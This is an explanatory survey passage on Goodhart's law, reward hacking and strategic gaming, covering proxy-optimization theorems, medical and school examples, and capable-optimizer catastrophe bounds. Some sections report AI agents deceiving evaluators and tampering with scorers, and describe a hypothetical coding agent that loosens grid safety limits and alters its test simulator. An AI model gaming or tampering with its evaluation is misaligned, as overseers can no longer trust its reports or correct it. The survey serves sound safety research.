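Whether the loss is unlimited also depends on the scale used to measure the target. The product ab ranks all splits exactly as log a + log b does, but it falls from 25 to 0, a total but finite loss. The scale matters when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who maximizes the expected value of log a + log b would refuse any gamble with a chance of b = 0, while someone who maximizes the expected value of ab would accept one for a large enough prize.

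### The theorem on unbounded loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalize this example to any number of goods. A state of the world consists of an amount of each good, and each good has a floor. A constraint limits which combinations are feasible, and more of any good always uses up more of what it allows. The target V is continuous and rises with every good. The proxy U is continuous and rises with every good it includes, but it leaves out at least one. A robot moves the world continuously from its initial state through feasible states, and eventually drives the proxy as high as it can go.

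Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted good is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted good slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured one, and raise the proxy further. They add that this final state need not be bad, as the case V = a + b shows.

The second theorem gives the condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy can make the target arbitrarily low. The condition is that, for every level v, the states that are feasible without the floors and worth at least v form a compact set, which here means a closed set that doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any omitted good and any level v, there is a floor for that good low enough that full optimization ends with the target at v or below. If the set is not compact for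 some v, the conclusion fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

Compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than v. When V = a + b and the budget is ten units, the feasible states worth at least v form an infinitely long strip, along which a can rise and b can fall without lowering V. The condition therefore fails, and optimizing a does no harm. Compactness typically holds when each good adds less value per unit of resource as it becomes more plentiful.

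The theorem also requires low floors. Since V rises with every good, it can never fall below its value when all goods are at their floors, so the loss is finite for any given set of floors. "Arbitrarily low utility" describes what happens across a series of problems with lower and lower floors, and applying it to a real case requires an argument that the floor there is very low.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, the designer of a content feed cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is their sum. The squares of the four amounts may total at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A proxy that includes only the first two leads to 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The loss is 29%, as in the square-root case, because the two examples differ only in their units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell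 write that the example meets the conditions of their theorem, but lower floors would make no difference. A negative amount has a positive square, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

The theorem covers only proxies that leave a good out entirely. Suppose there are ten units to divide between a and b, the target is log a + log b, and the proxy is 0.9 log a + 0.1 log b, which overweights a by a factor of nine. The optimizer stops at a = 9 and b = 1, where the target is 2.20. The loss is bounded because the proxy, like the target, makes b extremely valuable when little of it is left. Including b in the proxy isn't enough to bound the loss, though. The proxy 0.51a + 0.49b has nearly correct weights at the even split, but it treats the goods as substitutes, so the optimizer moves all ten units to a.

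Gao and colleagues liken this setting to learned reward models that fail to depend on relevant features of a response. The resemblance is closest when those features compete. In an answer of limited length, flattery takes up space that a correction could have used, while good spelling doesn't make the answer less accurate.

### Protecting the omitted goods

The remaining conditions are that the robot optimizes completely and that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that relaxing them can help. If the robot must keep every omitted good at its initial level, and the proxy values the measured goods as the target does when the omitted goods are at that level, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the target. This is difficult because the robot must avoid affecting goods that nobody has listed for it.

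The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot could destroy a large amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in a measured one before anyone reacts. The only safe response to such a robot is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted goods only as much as it must to increase the measured ones.

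For this robot, they define the sensitivity of a good as the value that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources it uses. If the proxy includes the goods with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy also improve the target. With the square-root target and a start at a = 1 and b = 9, a has a sensitivity of 0.5 and b has one of 0.17, so the proxy should include a. The sensitivities become equal when a and b are equal, and the human must stop the robot there. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state. At each step, the human picks a proxy that includes the most and the least sensitive goods, and the robot holds all the others constant.

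### Partial neglect

An agent may care somewhat about goods that nobody measures. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In their version, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the evaluation influences the agent's behaviour, and the rest of its motivation matches the target. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, so the target falls short of its best achievable value.

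This shortfall from the optimum may be small and need not take the target below the baseline. In the square-root example, an agent with λ = 0.5 chooses a = 8 and b = 2 and falls 5% short of the optimum. The shortfall is 23% at λ = 0.9 and approaches 29% as λ approaches 1. Wang and Huang also note that the distortion is milder when the same effort improves both measured and unmeasured qualities, as careful reasoning can improve both accuracy and coherence.

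They also argue that AI agents will do worse as they gain tools. Pairs of tools interact, so the number of qualities worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets grow more slowly. The measured share of qualities therefore shrinks towards zero. They conclude that the distortion must grow, but this doesn't follow from their model. The agent undervalues all unmeasured qualities by the same factor, so it still divides effort correctly among them. With λ = 0.5, square-root returns and equal weights, the loss is 5% when half the qualities are unmeasured and only 0.5% when 99% are. The conclusion does hold if evaluators keep the total weight of the evaluation constant and concentrate it on ever fewer qualities. The loss with 99% unmeasured is then about 80%.

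### Reversed rankings

Time is always a limited resource for an agent that acts over many steps, because time spent in one situation can't be spent in another. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask which proxies are safe for such agents whatever route the optimization takes. They call a proxy and a target hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the target.

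In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the counted rooms, so leaving it out can make the proxy score two policies equally when one is better, but it can't make the proxy rank the worse policy higher.

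The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the two-room proxy and is worth 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many situations and actions. If the agent may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the target does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. The same holds if the agent is restricted to policies within a small margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic ones. For a finite list of policies, they argue that other unhackable proxies always exist, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in their proof. No such proxy exists if the policies' average numbers of visits to each combination of situation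 and action all lie on one straight line.

The general result has a geometric explanation. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each combination of situation and action. The proxy and target rewards therefore each define a direction in the space of visit frequencies. Unless these directions coincide, some small change in visit frequencies raises the proxy reward and lowers the target reward, and a rich enough set of policies always allows such a change.

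Knowing that a proxy is hackable therefore gives us almost no information about the size of the loss. If the two directions differ by one degree, a step that raises the proxy can lower the target by at most 1.7% of what a step of the same length directly against the target would. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise with a family of measures of the distance between two reward functions. In any given environment, the worst loss from switching to a policy that scores at least as high on the proxy is proportional to this distance, up to constant factors, so a hackable proxy that is close to the target can do only a little harm.

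Optimizing a hackable proxy may never produce a reversal, in which the proxy score rises and the target value falls. The robot with the attic-only proxy does no harm if it starts out cleaning nothing and learns to clean the attic. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of hackability as arguably too strict, partly because it treats proxy and target symmetrically. A policy with a low proxy score and a very high target value is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if optimization is unlikely to find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a way to solve climate change. They suggest counting only reversals larger than some margin.

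*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives such a margin for a related problem, in which an agent plans with an imperfect model of how the world responds to its actions. Almost every such model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. But suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent looks about ten steps ahead, and the model's predicted probability of any set of next situations is off by at most 0.001. Then, if one policy beats another by more than 0.1 in the model, it cannot be worse by more than 0.1 in reality, where the maximum total reward is 10.

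### Why the target can drop at a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why a target may first rise and then fall. The paper represents each policy by its occupancy measure. Together, these measures form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners represent deterministic policies. The angle θ between proxy and target, measured within the space that this solid spans, is zero exactly when both rank all policies the same way.

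An optimizer in the interior of the polytope can move in the direction of the proxy, and if θ is below 90 degrees, the target rises too. When the optimizer reaches a face, it has to move along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the target.

The ten units give a flat example. Suppose the proxy is a and the target is a + 2b, which puts them 63 degrees apart. The optimizer starts with two units of each good and six unused. It first adds the six unused units to a, which raises the target from 6 to 12 and reaches the limit of ten units at a = 8 and b = 2. To increase a further, it must take from b. When b reaches zero, the target has fallen to 10, still well above the baseline of 6. An optimizer that started at the limit, with five units of each, would lower the target from 15 to 10 without any initial gain.

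Each time the path meets a new face, it turns further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less per unit of distance. The target therefore becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues, though this is less likely when θ is small. In the example, if the target were a + b, θ would be 45 degrees and the target would stay constant along the boundary. If θ were smaller, the target would rise.

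The loss in this setting is always finite because the polytope is bounded and the target is linear on it. Along any path, the loss is at most the difference in target value between the best and worst policies.

### How often the target dropped

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such drops are in small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 situations. In each run, they drew two reward functions at random. They used one as the target and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies at different angles from the target. They then optimized each proxy at increasing strength, using two methods that start from random behaviour.

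The target dropped from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, counting drops of any size. This figure doesn't show how often the target fell below the baseline. In a further set of random environments, the average drop, estimated from a fitted trend and including runs with no drop, was about 1% of the distance between the worst and best policies when the discount factor was 0.9. Drops tended to be larger for proxies at wider angles and for agents that gave more weight to the future. The number of situations made no detectable difference.

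They also derived a rule for stopping in time. If the angle between proxy and target is known to be at most θ, a step is guaranteed not to lower the target as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance is at least sin θ times its gain in the polytope's interior. The rule is to stop when the gain falls below that level, which is 17% of the proxy's initial rate for an angle of 10 degrees and 87% for 60 degrees. In the example with the target a + 2b, the threshold is 89% and the rate along the boundary is 71%, so the rule stops the optimizer at the peak. The guarantees from a known correlation r have the same break-even point if r = cos θ, but they use chi-squared divergence as the distance and apply to the whole change in policy.

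The rule removed every drop in the experiments, but it gave up a lot of the target's reward. Compared with full optimization, the average loss ranged from 10% in the random environments to 44% on the grids with a cliff. Losses also varied widely between runs. In the random environments, the median loss was only about 0.1%, but some runs lost nearly all the reward.

The rule gives up reward because it protects against a drop in every target within the angle θ, and most of those targets would have kept rising. Even in runs where the target did drop, stopping early lost reward on average unless the drop exceeded about a fifth of the range. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential. The rule also depends on a correct θ, and if the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

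### Random rewards and real proxies

These experiments show that an ordinary optimizer can lower the target even when the scores aren't noisy and nobody is gaming the measure, but not how often this happens with proxies that people design or train. The 19.3% is an average over a particular mix of environments, discount factors and angles, and a different mix would give a different figure.

Unrelated random rewards would be a poor model of a proxy. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all reward functions are roughly at right angles to each other. Blending the target into the proxy partly solves this problem, but the resulting proxies span a wide range of angles, and nobody knows where in that range real proxies lie. If developers choose proxies much closer to their targets than a typical blend, the experiments overstate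 the risk.

Experiments that use random blends as proxies could understate how often optimization does harm. A random blend gets every part of the target slightly wrong at random, whereas designers tend to leave out whole goods that are hard to measure, such as community well-being, and those goods may compete directly with the measured ones. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who wrote plausible proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Nine settings chosen to study the problem can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that the errors people actually make may be worse than random ones of similar size.

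For learned reward models, the angle itself is hard to use, because an estimate from ordinary responses would miss the errors on unusual ones.

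## Measures that do not cause the target, and agents that game the measure

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagine a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, and parents who respond by filling an attic with unread books. The number of books is a good proxy for school performance only until parents start buying books to get their children admitted.

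A measure can be spoiled by the people who use it or the people it measures. If an education ministry delivers books to every home to raise grades, and the books stay unread, the failure is causal Goodhart, because the ministry has changed something that accompanies good grades without producing them. If a school selects students by the number of books in their homes, and parents buy books to get a child admitted, the failure is adversarial Goodhart.

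### Observing a high score and setting one

Suppose a family's interest in education, C, affects both the child's grades V and the number of books U:

V = C + E₁ and U = C + E₂,

where C, E₁ and E₂ are independent standard normals. The correlation between proxy and target is 0.5, and E[V | U = u] = u/2. A school that finds a home four units above average in books can expect a child two units above average in grades. But someone who delivers books until U reaches 4 changes only E₂, so the child's expected grades stay where they were. Statisticians write E[V | do(U = u)] for the expected target when someone sets the proxy to u. Here it is zero for every u.

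We can't tell whether extra books raise grades from records of homes where nobody has intervened to change the number of books. If each extra book did raise grades by half a unit, so that V = U/2 plus independent noise of variance 1.5, the records would have exactly the same distribution.

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three causal diagrams in which a regulator's action breaks the link between measure and target:

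| Diagram | What the regulator sets | Example | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target ← X → measure | The shared cause X | A teacher trains general test-taking skills that affect two tests | Can rise |
| Target → X → measure | The intermediary X | A teacher dictates the exam answers | None |
| Any | The measure itself | A teacher changes the marks | None |

In each case the measure also becomes less informative. In the book example, if every family had the same interest in education, the correlation between books and grades would drop from 0.5 to zero, and selecting by books would no longer select for grades. Manheim and Garrabrant add that a regulator can cause such a failure even while understanding the system perfectly well. For example, building many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind enough to invalidate the measurements used to choose the site.

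### Wasted effort and side effects

When the proxy has no influence on the target, an intervention that raises the proxy changes the expected target only through its side effects. Apart from those, the only loss is the effort spent. Raising the proxy further does no harm in itself, unlike in the earlier examples, where higher scores came from worse outcomes. But the correlation between proxy and target does not limit how large the side effects can be.

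Medicine has a well-documented case. Low levels of HDL cholesterol, the "good cholesterol", predicted heart disease among 2,815 people in the Framingham Heart Study, and larger studies found the same pattern. According to *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease*, later genetic studies and trials suggest that HDL cholesterol is a marker of other problems and not a cause. By then, drug companies had developed drugs that raise it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019), in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*, review the four that reached large trials:

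| Drug | Patients in the trial | Change in HDL cholesterol | Major cardiovascular events, drug against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +25% | 8.3% against 8.0% |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | 12.9% against 12.8% |
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | 6.2% against 5.0% |
| Anacetrapib | About 30,000 | Roughly doubled | 9% fewer |

*The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes* calls dalcetrapib the purest test of the HDL hypothesis, because it left LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, unchanged. Dalcetrapib had no detectable effect on cardiovascular events, so the loss was mostly wasted effort. With torcetrapib, most of the loss came from side effects. The investigators stopped the trial early after 93 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the placebo group. The drug raised blood pressure by about 5 points, and later analyses traced this to aldosterone,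 a hormone unrelated to the drug's intended action.

Anacetrapib did help, but probably by lowering harmful cholesterol rather than by raising HDL cholesterol. Armitage and colleagues note that variants of the CETP gene that leave the harmful cholesterol particles unchanged have no effect on cardiovascular risk. The increase in HDL cholesterol did not predict any of these results.

The problem showed up in trials because they measured the target directly. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that checking in advance whether a proxy causes the target is much harder than it sounds. Even randomized trials don't reveal the causal structure well unless they cover every combination of factors, and ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. Each trial in the table established what one drug does, and only several of them together, along with the genetic evidence, cast doubt on whether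 HDL cholesterol itself is a cause.

### Learning algorithms and shared causes

Learning algorithms can make the ministry's mistake. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, conclude that a model that learns without taking account of the causal structure behind its data ends up with proxy and target misaligned. They distinguish three such structures, one of which is a hidden common cause. An underlying causal connection therefore does not prevent misalignment if the learner ignores it.

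Whether a learner is misled by such a measure also depends on how it gets its data. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example in which an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy took, learned to pursue a variable that was correlated with its goal but didn't reliably cause it. An on-policy algorithm, which learns from the results of its current policy, did not. But learning from one's own actions helps only if the feedback reflects the target, because an algorithm that receives the proxy as its reward gets no sign that the target hasn't changed.

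Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example for reward models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. They expect optimization to produce longer answers that are no better, and the effect to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

Whether rewarding length makes answers more informative depends on how the long answers are produced. Best-of-n sampling selects among the reference policy's answers without changing how they are written, so if that policy's long answers are usually the informative ones, picking a long one still helps on average. Padding makes an answer longer without adding information. A policy trained with a KL penalty can learn to pad more often if the reference policy ever pads. Once a very long answer is more likely to come from padding than from added information, optimizing harder for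 length favours padding.

### Why past data cannot limit gaming

Suppose two towns have identical school records, but books cost 1 dollar each in one town and 1,000 dollars in the other. Both schools announce that they will admit children from homes with at least 100 books. Almost nothing changes in the town where books are expensive, but in the town where they are cheap, every family that wants a place reaches 100 books, and the measure no longer distinguishes between applicants. Because the old records are identical, no statistic computed from them could have predicted this difference, even if they showed a perfect correlation between books and grades.

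The guarantees in earlier sections rely on properties of the error under the reference policy, such as its average size or how heavy its tail is. An agent who games the measure learns the rule, then replaces that error with one chosen to serve the agent's own goals.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In one, the "cobra effect", the regulator's own incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before, leaving the target worse than its baseline.

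The other way to game a measure requires no incentive from the regulator. An agent who knows the regulator's proxy U = V + X can fill the pool with options that have a large error X and serve the agent's own goal. For instance, a contractor who knows that a city picks projects by forecast savings can propose only profitable projects whose forecasts are too optimistic. The city then selects for high X, and so for the contractor's profit.

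### The cost of gaming as a limit

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a two-player game. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant sees the rule and can change their features at a cost. Contestant does so only if the change costs less than acceptance is worth, which limits how much anyone will change.

Suppose a school place is worth 1,000 dollars to every family and books cost 20 dollars each. A family will buy up to 49 books to get in, so if the pass mark is 100, every family that started with at least 51 gets in. The school can restore its original selection exactly by raising the pass mark to 149. Families that started with at least 100 books then pass, but those with 99 do not, because they would have to spend the full 1,000 dollars that a place is worth. However, deserving families with between 100 and 148 books must now buy useless ones. Jury's payoff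 in the model measures only accuracy, so it does not include this waste.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form. They do here, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 more books. For general costs, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard. They also tested their method on spam in a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier when there was only a little gaming, even though they had estimated the spammers' costs only roughly. They argue that keeping the rule secret is not a robust alternative, because outsiders can often work it out from its decisions.

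Charles Goodhart himself returned to the subject with a model of rules that give a numerical score. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a linear prediction to honest data and then applies it to people who want a high prediction. If a feature has slope β in the prediction, and changing it by a costs (c/2)a², a person will change it by β/c. This raises the prediction by

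β²/c,

and costs the person half as much. With β = 2 and c = 10, the prediction rises by 0.4 and the person spends 0.2. The distortion is finite for any positive cost, but it grows with the square of the slope, so heavy reliance on one feature invites much more gaming than light reliance on several.

A statistician who knows c can subtract 0.4 from everyone's prediction and predict as accurately as before. People will still manipulate, because anyone who stopped would lose 0.4 and save only 0.2. Hennessy and Goodhart call this an inefficient equilibrium, since everyone gives up 0.2 to manipulate and nobody gains. They show that a planner who cared about this waste would choose smaller slopes than the statistician.

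Such a correction may not exist if the cost of changing a feature depends on the percentage change. Suppose a lender subtracts p points for each unit of reported debt and, given the cost of hiding debt, borrowers hide a fraction p/10 of it. The effective penalty per unit of true debt is then p(1 − p/10), which peaks at 2.5 points when p is 5. At p = 8, borrowers hide 80% of their debt and the effective penalty falls to 1.6. If the right penalty under honest reporting is 3 points, the lender can't achieve it at any p.

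### When some people game more cheaply

If everyone faces the same cost, as in the example with β = 2, gaming raises every score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. But real people's costs differ. With a slope of 1, a person with cost c has an error of 1/c, so the distribution of costs determines the tail of the error. Suppose the target is standard normal and unrelated to the costs. If nobody's cost is below 0.1, no error exceeds 10, and by the earlier theorem on light-tailed errors, stricter selection raises the expected target without limit. But if costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t. This tail is heavy enough that the expected target returns to the baseline as selection gets stricter, because the top scorers are nearly all people whose cost is close to zero.

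When applicants with a higher target value V also have higher gaming costs c, selecting by score can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose half the applicants have V = 1 and c = 1, so they score 2, and the other half have V = 0 and c = 0.25, so they score 4. Choosing the top half yields an average target of 0, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random. Gaming helps selection when applicants with higher V have lower gaming costs. In simulations in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), manipulation sometimes improved predictions because the willingness to manipulate revealed something about the person.

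Björkegren and colleagues also directly measured how hard it is for people to game different measures. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, and paid them to change particular habits. People found it easier to change outgoing calls and texts than incoming ones, and easier to change average call length than its variability. The researchers then offered rewards of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. Revealing the decision rule reduced predictive performance by 23% on average for standard methods, and by about 8% for a rule that accounted for how hard each habit was to change.

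### Improvement or manipulation

In the cases so far, people could raise their scores only by gaming, but many people can also raise them by improving what the score measures. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) counts changing a feature as real improvement if the feature affects the target, and as gaming if it doesn't.

Let a person receive b for each unit of proxy score. Improving the target by a units costs (r/2)a² and also raises the proxy by a. Manipulation raises only the proxy, by m units at a cost of (g/2)m². The person pursues each route until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives

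a = b/r and m = b/g.

The target rises by b/r, and the gap between proxy and target by b/g. For b = 1 and r = 1:

| Cost of gaming, g | Real improvement | Manipulation | Share of the proxy gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The target is as high in the last row as in the first, even though easy gaming makes the score nearly meaningless. The target falls below the baseline only if manipulation itself damages it. If each unit of manipulation destroys h units of the target, the net change is b(1/r − h/g), which is negative when g is less than hr. Raising the reward b increases the gain or loss proportionally but doesn't change its sign.

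People split their effort between the two routes because each route gets harder the more they use it. If neither did, they would use only the easier one, and only a cap on total effort would limit the distortion. A pass mark can also lead people to use only one route. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), improvement guarantees acceptance, while manipulation may fail. When improvement is easy, some people improve, and manipulation appeals mainly to those already close to passing. When improvement is hard, everyone who acts at all manipulates.

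Manipulation can also displace real work, because both take time. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study a student who divides a fixed number of hours between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. A teacher can still make studying the best choice by counting both scores equally, since an hour of studying then adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points and the student stops studying.

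Kleinberg and Raghavan find exactly when grading can induce a student to study. Matching the effect of an hour's study takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, which is more than an hour in total, so a grading rule can make studying the better choice. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the same effect would take only 0.8 hours. The student could then replace any study time and have time to spare, so no grading rule that rewards higher scores would induce any studying. They prove this for all such rules, however complicated, and show that whenever some rule can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

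The student switches from studying to cheating when cheating adds 4 points an hour, so getting slightly better at cheating can take the student from studying all the time to not studying at all. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to more general costs and to people who don't fully understand the rule.

### When the gaming party is the optimized system

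An AI system trained on a proxy can itself game that proxy. In the two-route model, growing ability lowers both the difficulty of real work, r, and the difficulty of gaming, g. If both halve, the target gain and the distortion double, and the real share of the proxy gain stays the same. If g falls faster than r, the target can fall. For example, with b = 1, h = 0.5, r = 1 and g = 4, the target rises by about 0.9. If r then drops to 0.5 and g to 0.1, the target falls by 3, even though the system has become twice as good at real work.

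There are reasons to expect such an imbalance. Some tasks stay hard no matter how capable the system is, while a fixed evaluator doesn't get harder to fool. People who cheat risk their jobs and reputations, but a system in training faces only the penalties its developers build in. Once it discovers an exploit, it can often reuse it with almost no effort.

Recent evidence fits this account. The evaluation organization METR (2026) found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. It knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) describes a case that METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which AI agents joined a cyberattack. The most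 common reason they gave was to learn how their test was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scorer. Most gaming is less dramatic. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), today's models rarely fail at a task completely but learn to look good under evaluation.

Wang and Huang conjecture that above some threshold of capability, an agent starts to weaken the evaluation itself, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. Below the threshold, the agent gains more from real work, but the returns to real work diminish, and eventually it gains more by degrading the evaluation. Just above the threshold, an increase in capability could leave the agent's principal worse off, which they call a capability trap. They present this as a conjecture because part of the proof is missing. They also assume that evaluation never covers more of an agent's work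 as the agent becomes more capable, which could fail if developers use equally capable systems as evaluators.

To limit the loss when an AI system games its measure, we need to know how easily it can do so. One way to find out, based on the Kenyan experiment, is to reward the system for finding flaws in the evaluator and record how much search it needs. The result applies only to systems of similar ability, since a stronger one may find an easier exploit. For the same reason, Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating their overoptimization curves to models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

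## Whether a very capable optimizer needs a nearly complete proxy

In many of the cases so far, the optimizer's limits kept the loss bounded. Best-of-n sampling can only return a response it has drawn, and people stop gaming a measure when the effort outweighs the reward. Marklund and colleagues, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows exactly how the world responds to its actions and always finds the plan with the highest proxy score. They prove that under certain conditions such an agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy carries a very large amount of information about the target. This is the strongest formal case that losses do not stay bounded.

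### Two reference values

The theorem compares two ways of acting without information. An uninformed policy depends on neither the target nor the environment. The contemporary value, c, is the best average target value that any such policy achieves. An agent that acts at random is too incompetent to do much good or harm. A robot controlled by a neural network with random weights, for example, will probably just fall over. So c roughly equals the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.

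An uninformed reward also carries no information about the target, but the agent that maximizes it understands the environment perfectly. For example, the robot might be superintelligent and rewarded according to how a random neural network scores its camera images. The primordial value, p, is the best average target value that maximizing an uninformed reward achieves. Marklund and colleagues expect p to be far below c, because a world rearranged to produce high-scoring images might look nothing like the present one. The values c and p play much the same roles as the no-agent and orthogonal values in their other paper, but here performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold s, which lies between p and c.

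They illustrate the gap with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that edits the code at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A highly capable agent whose proxy rewards fewer power outages and more passed safety tests could loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that runs the tests. These changes would improve its score while increasing the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could fix this flaw after noticing it, but there may be far too many flaws to rule out in advance.

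### How many bits a safe proxy needs

In the model, an outcome is a complete history, such as everything the grid's software will ever log. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that if an agent that maximizes the proxy U achieves an expected target value of at least s, then

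I(V; U) ≥ (1/a) · D(s ‖ p + σ/2).

The left-hand side is the mutual information between target and proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about the target. The designer needs a message at least this long to specify the proxy, whether the message is computer code or a set of human judgments. On the right, σ is the standard deviation of the target value when the agent maximizes an unrelated reward, and D is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

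D(s ‖ q) = s · log(s/q) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − q)),

with logarithms to base 2. The theorem assumes that the target values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are also independent of what the agent can attain.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe (V = 1) or unsafe (V = 0). Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, each outcome is attainable with probability 1/1,000, and 95% of policies lead to safe outcomes. Then p is 0.01 and c is 0.95. In this case the bound holds with p in place of p + σ/2. For a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 1,000 × 5.5, or about 5,500 bits.

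The 5.5 bits are the information needed to pick a safe outcome 90% of the time instead of 1%. The factor of 1,000 arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to attain. If all outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, the agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The proxy must therefore rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. Since the values are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others.

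The same calculation limits what an agent can achieve with a less informative proxy:

| Bits the proxy carries about the target | Upper limit on the expected target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 |
| 5,500 | 0.90 |
| 6,000 | 0.95 |

Leaving the agent switched off is worth 0.95, so running it on a proxy with fewer than about 6,000 bits makes things worse. The bound is also roughly the right size, because a list of 2,300 safe outcomes, which takes about 19,000 bits to write down, has a 90% chance of including an attainable one.

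These are small numbers by the standards of modern AI. When a person compares two responses chosen in advance, the answer carries at most one bit of information, but developers can collect many thousands of answers. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on how large the two factors actually are. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need a list of millions or billions of outcomes.

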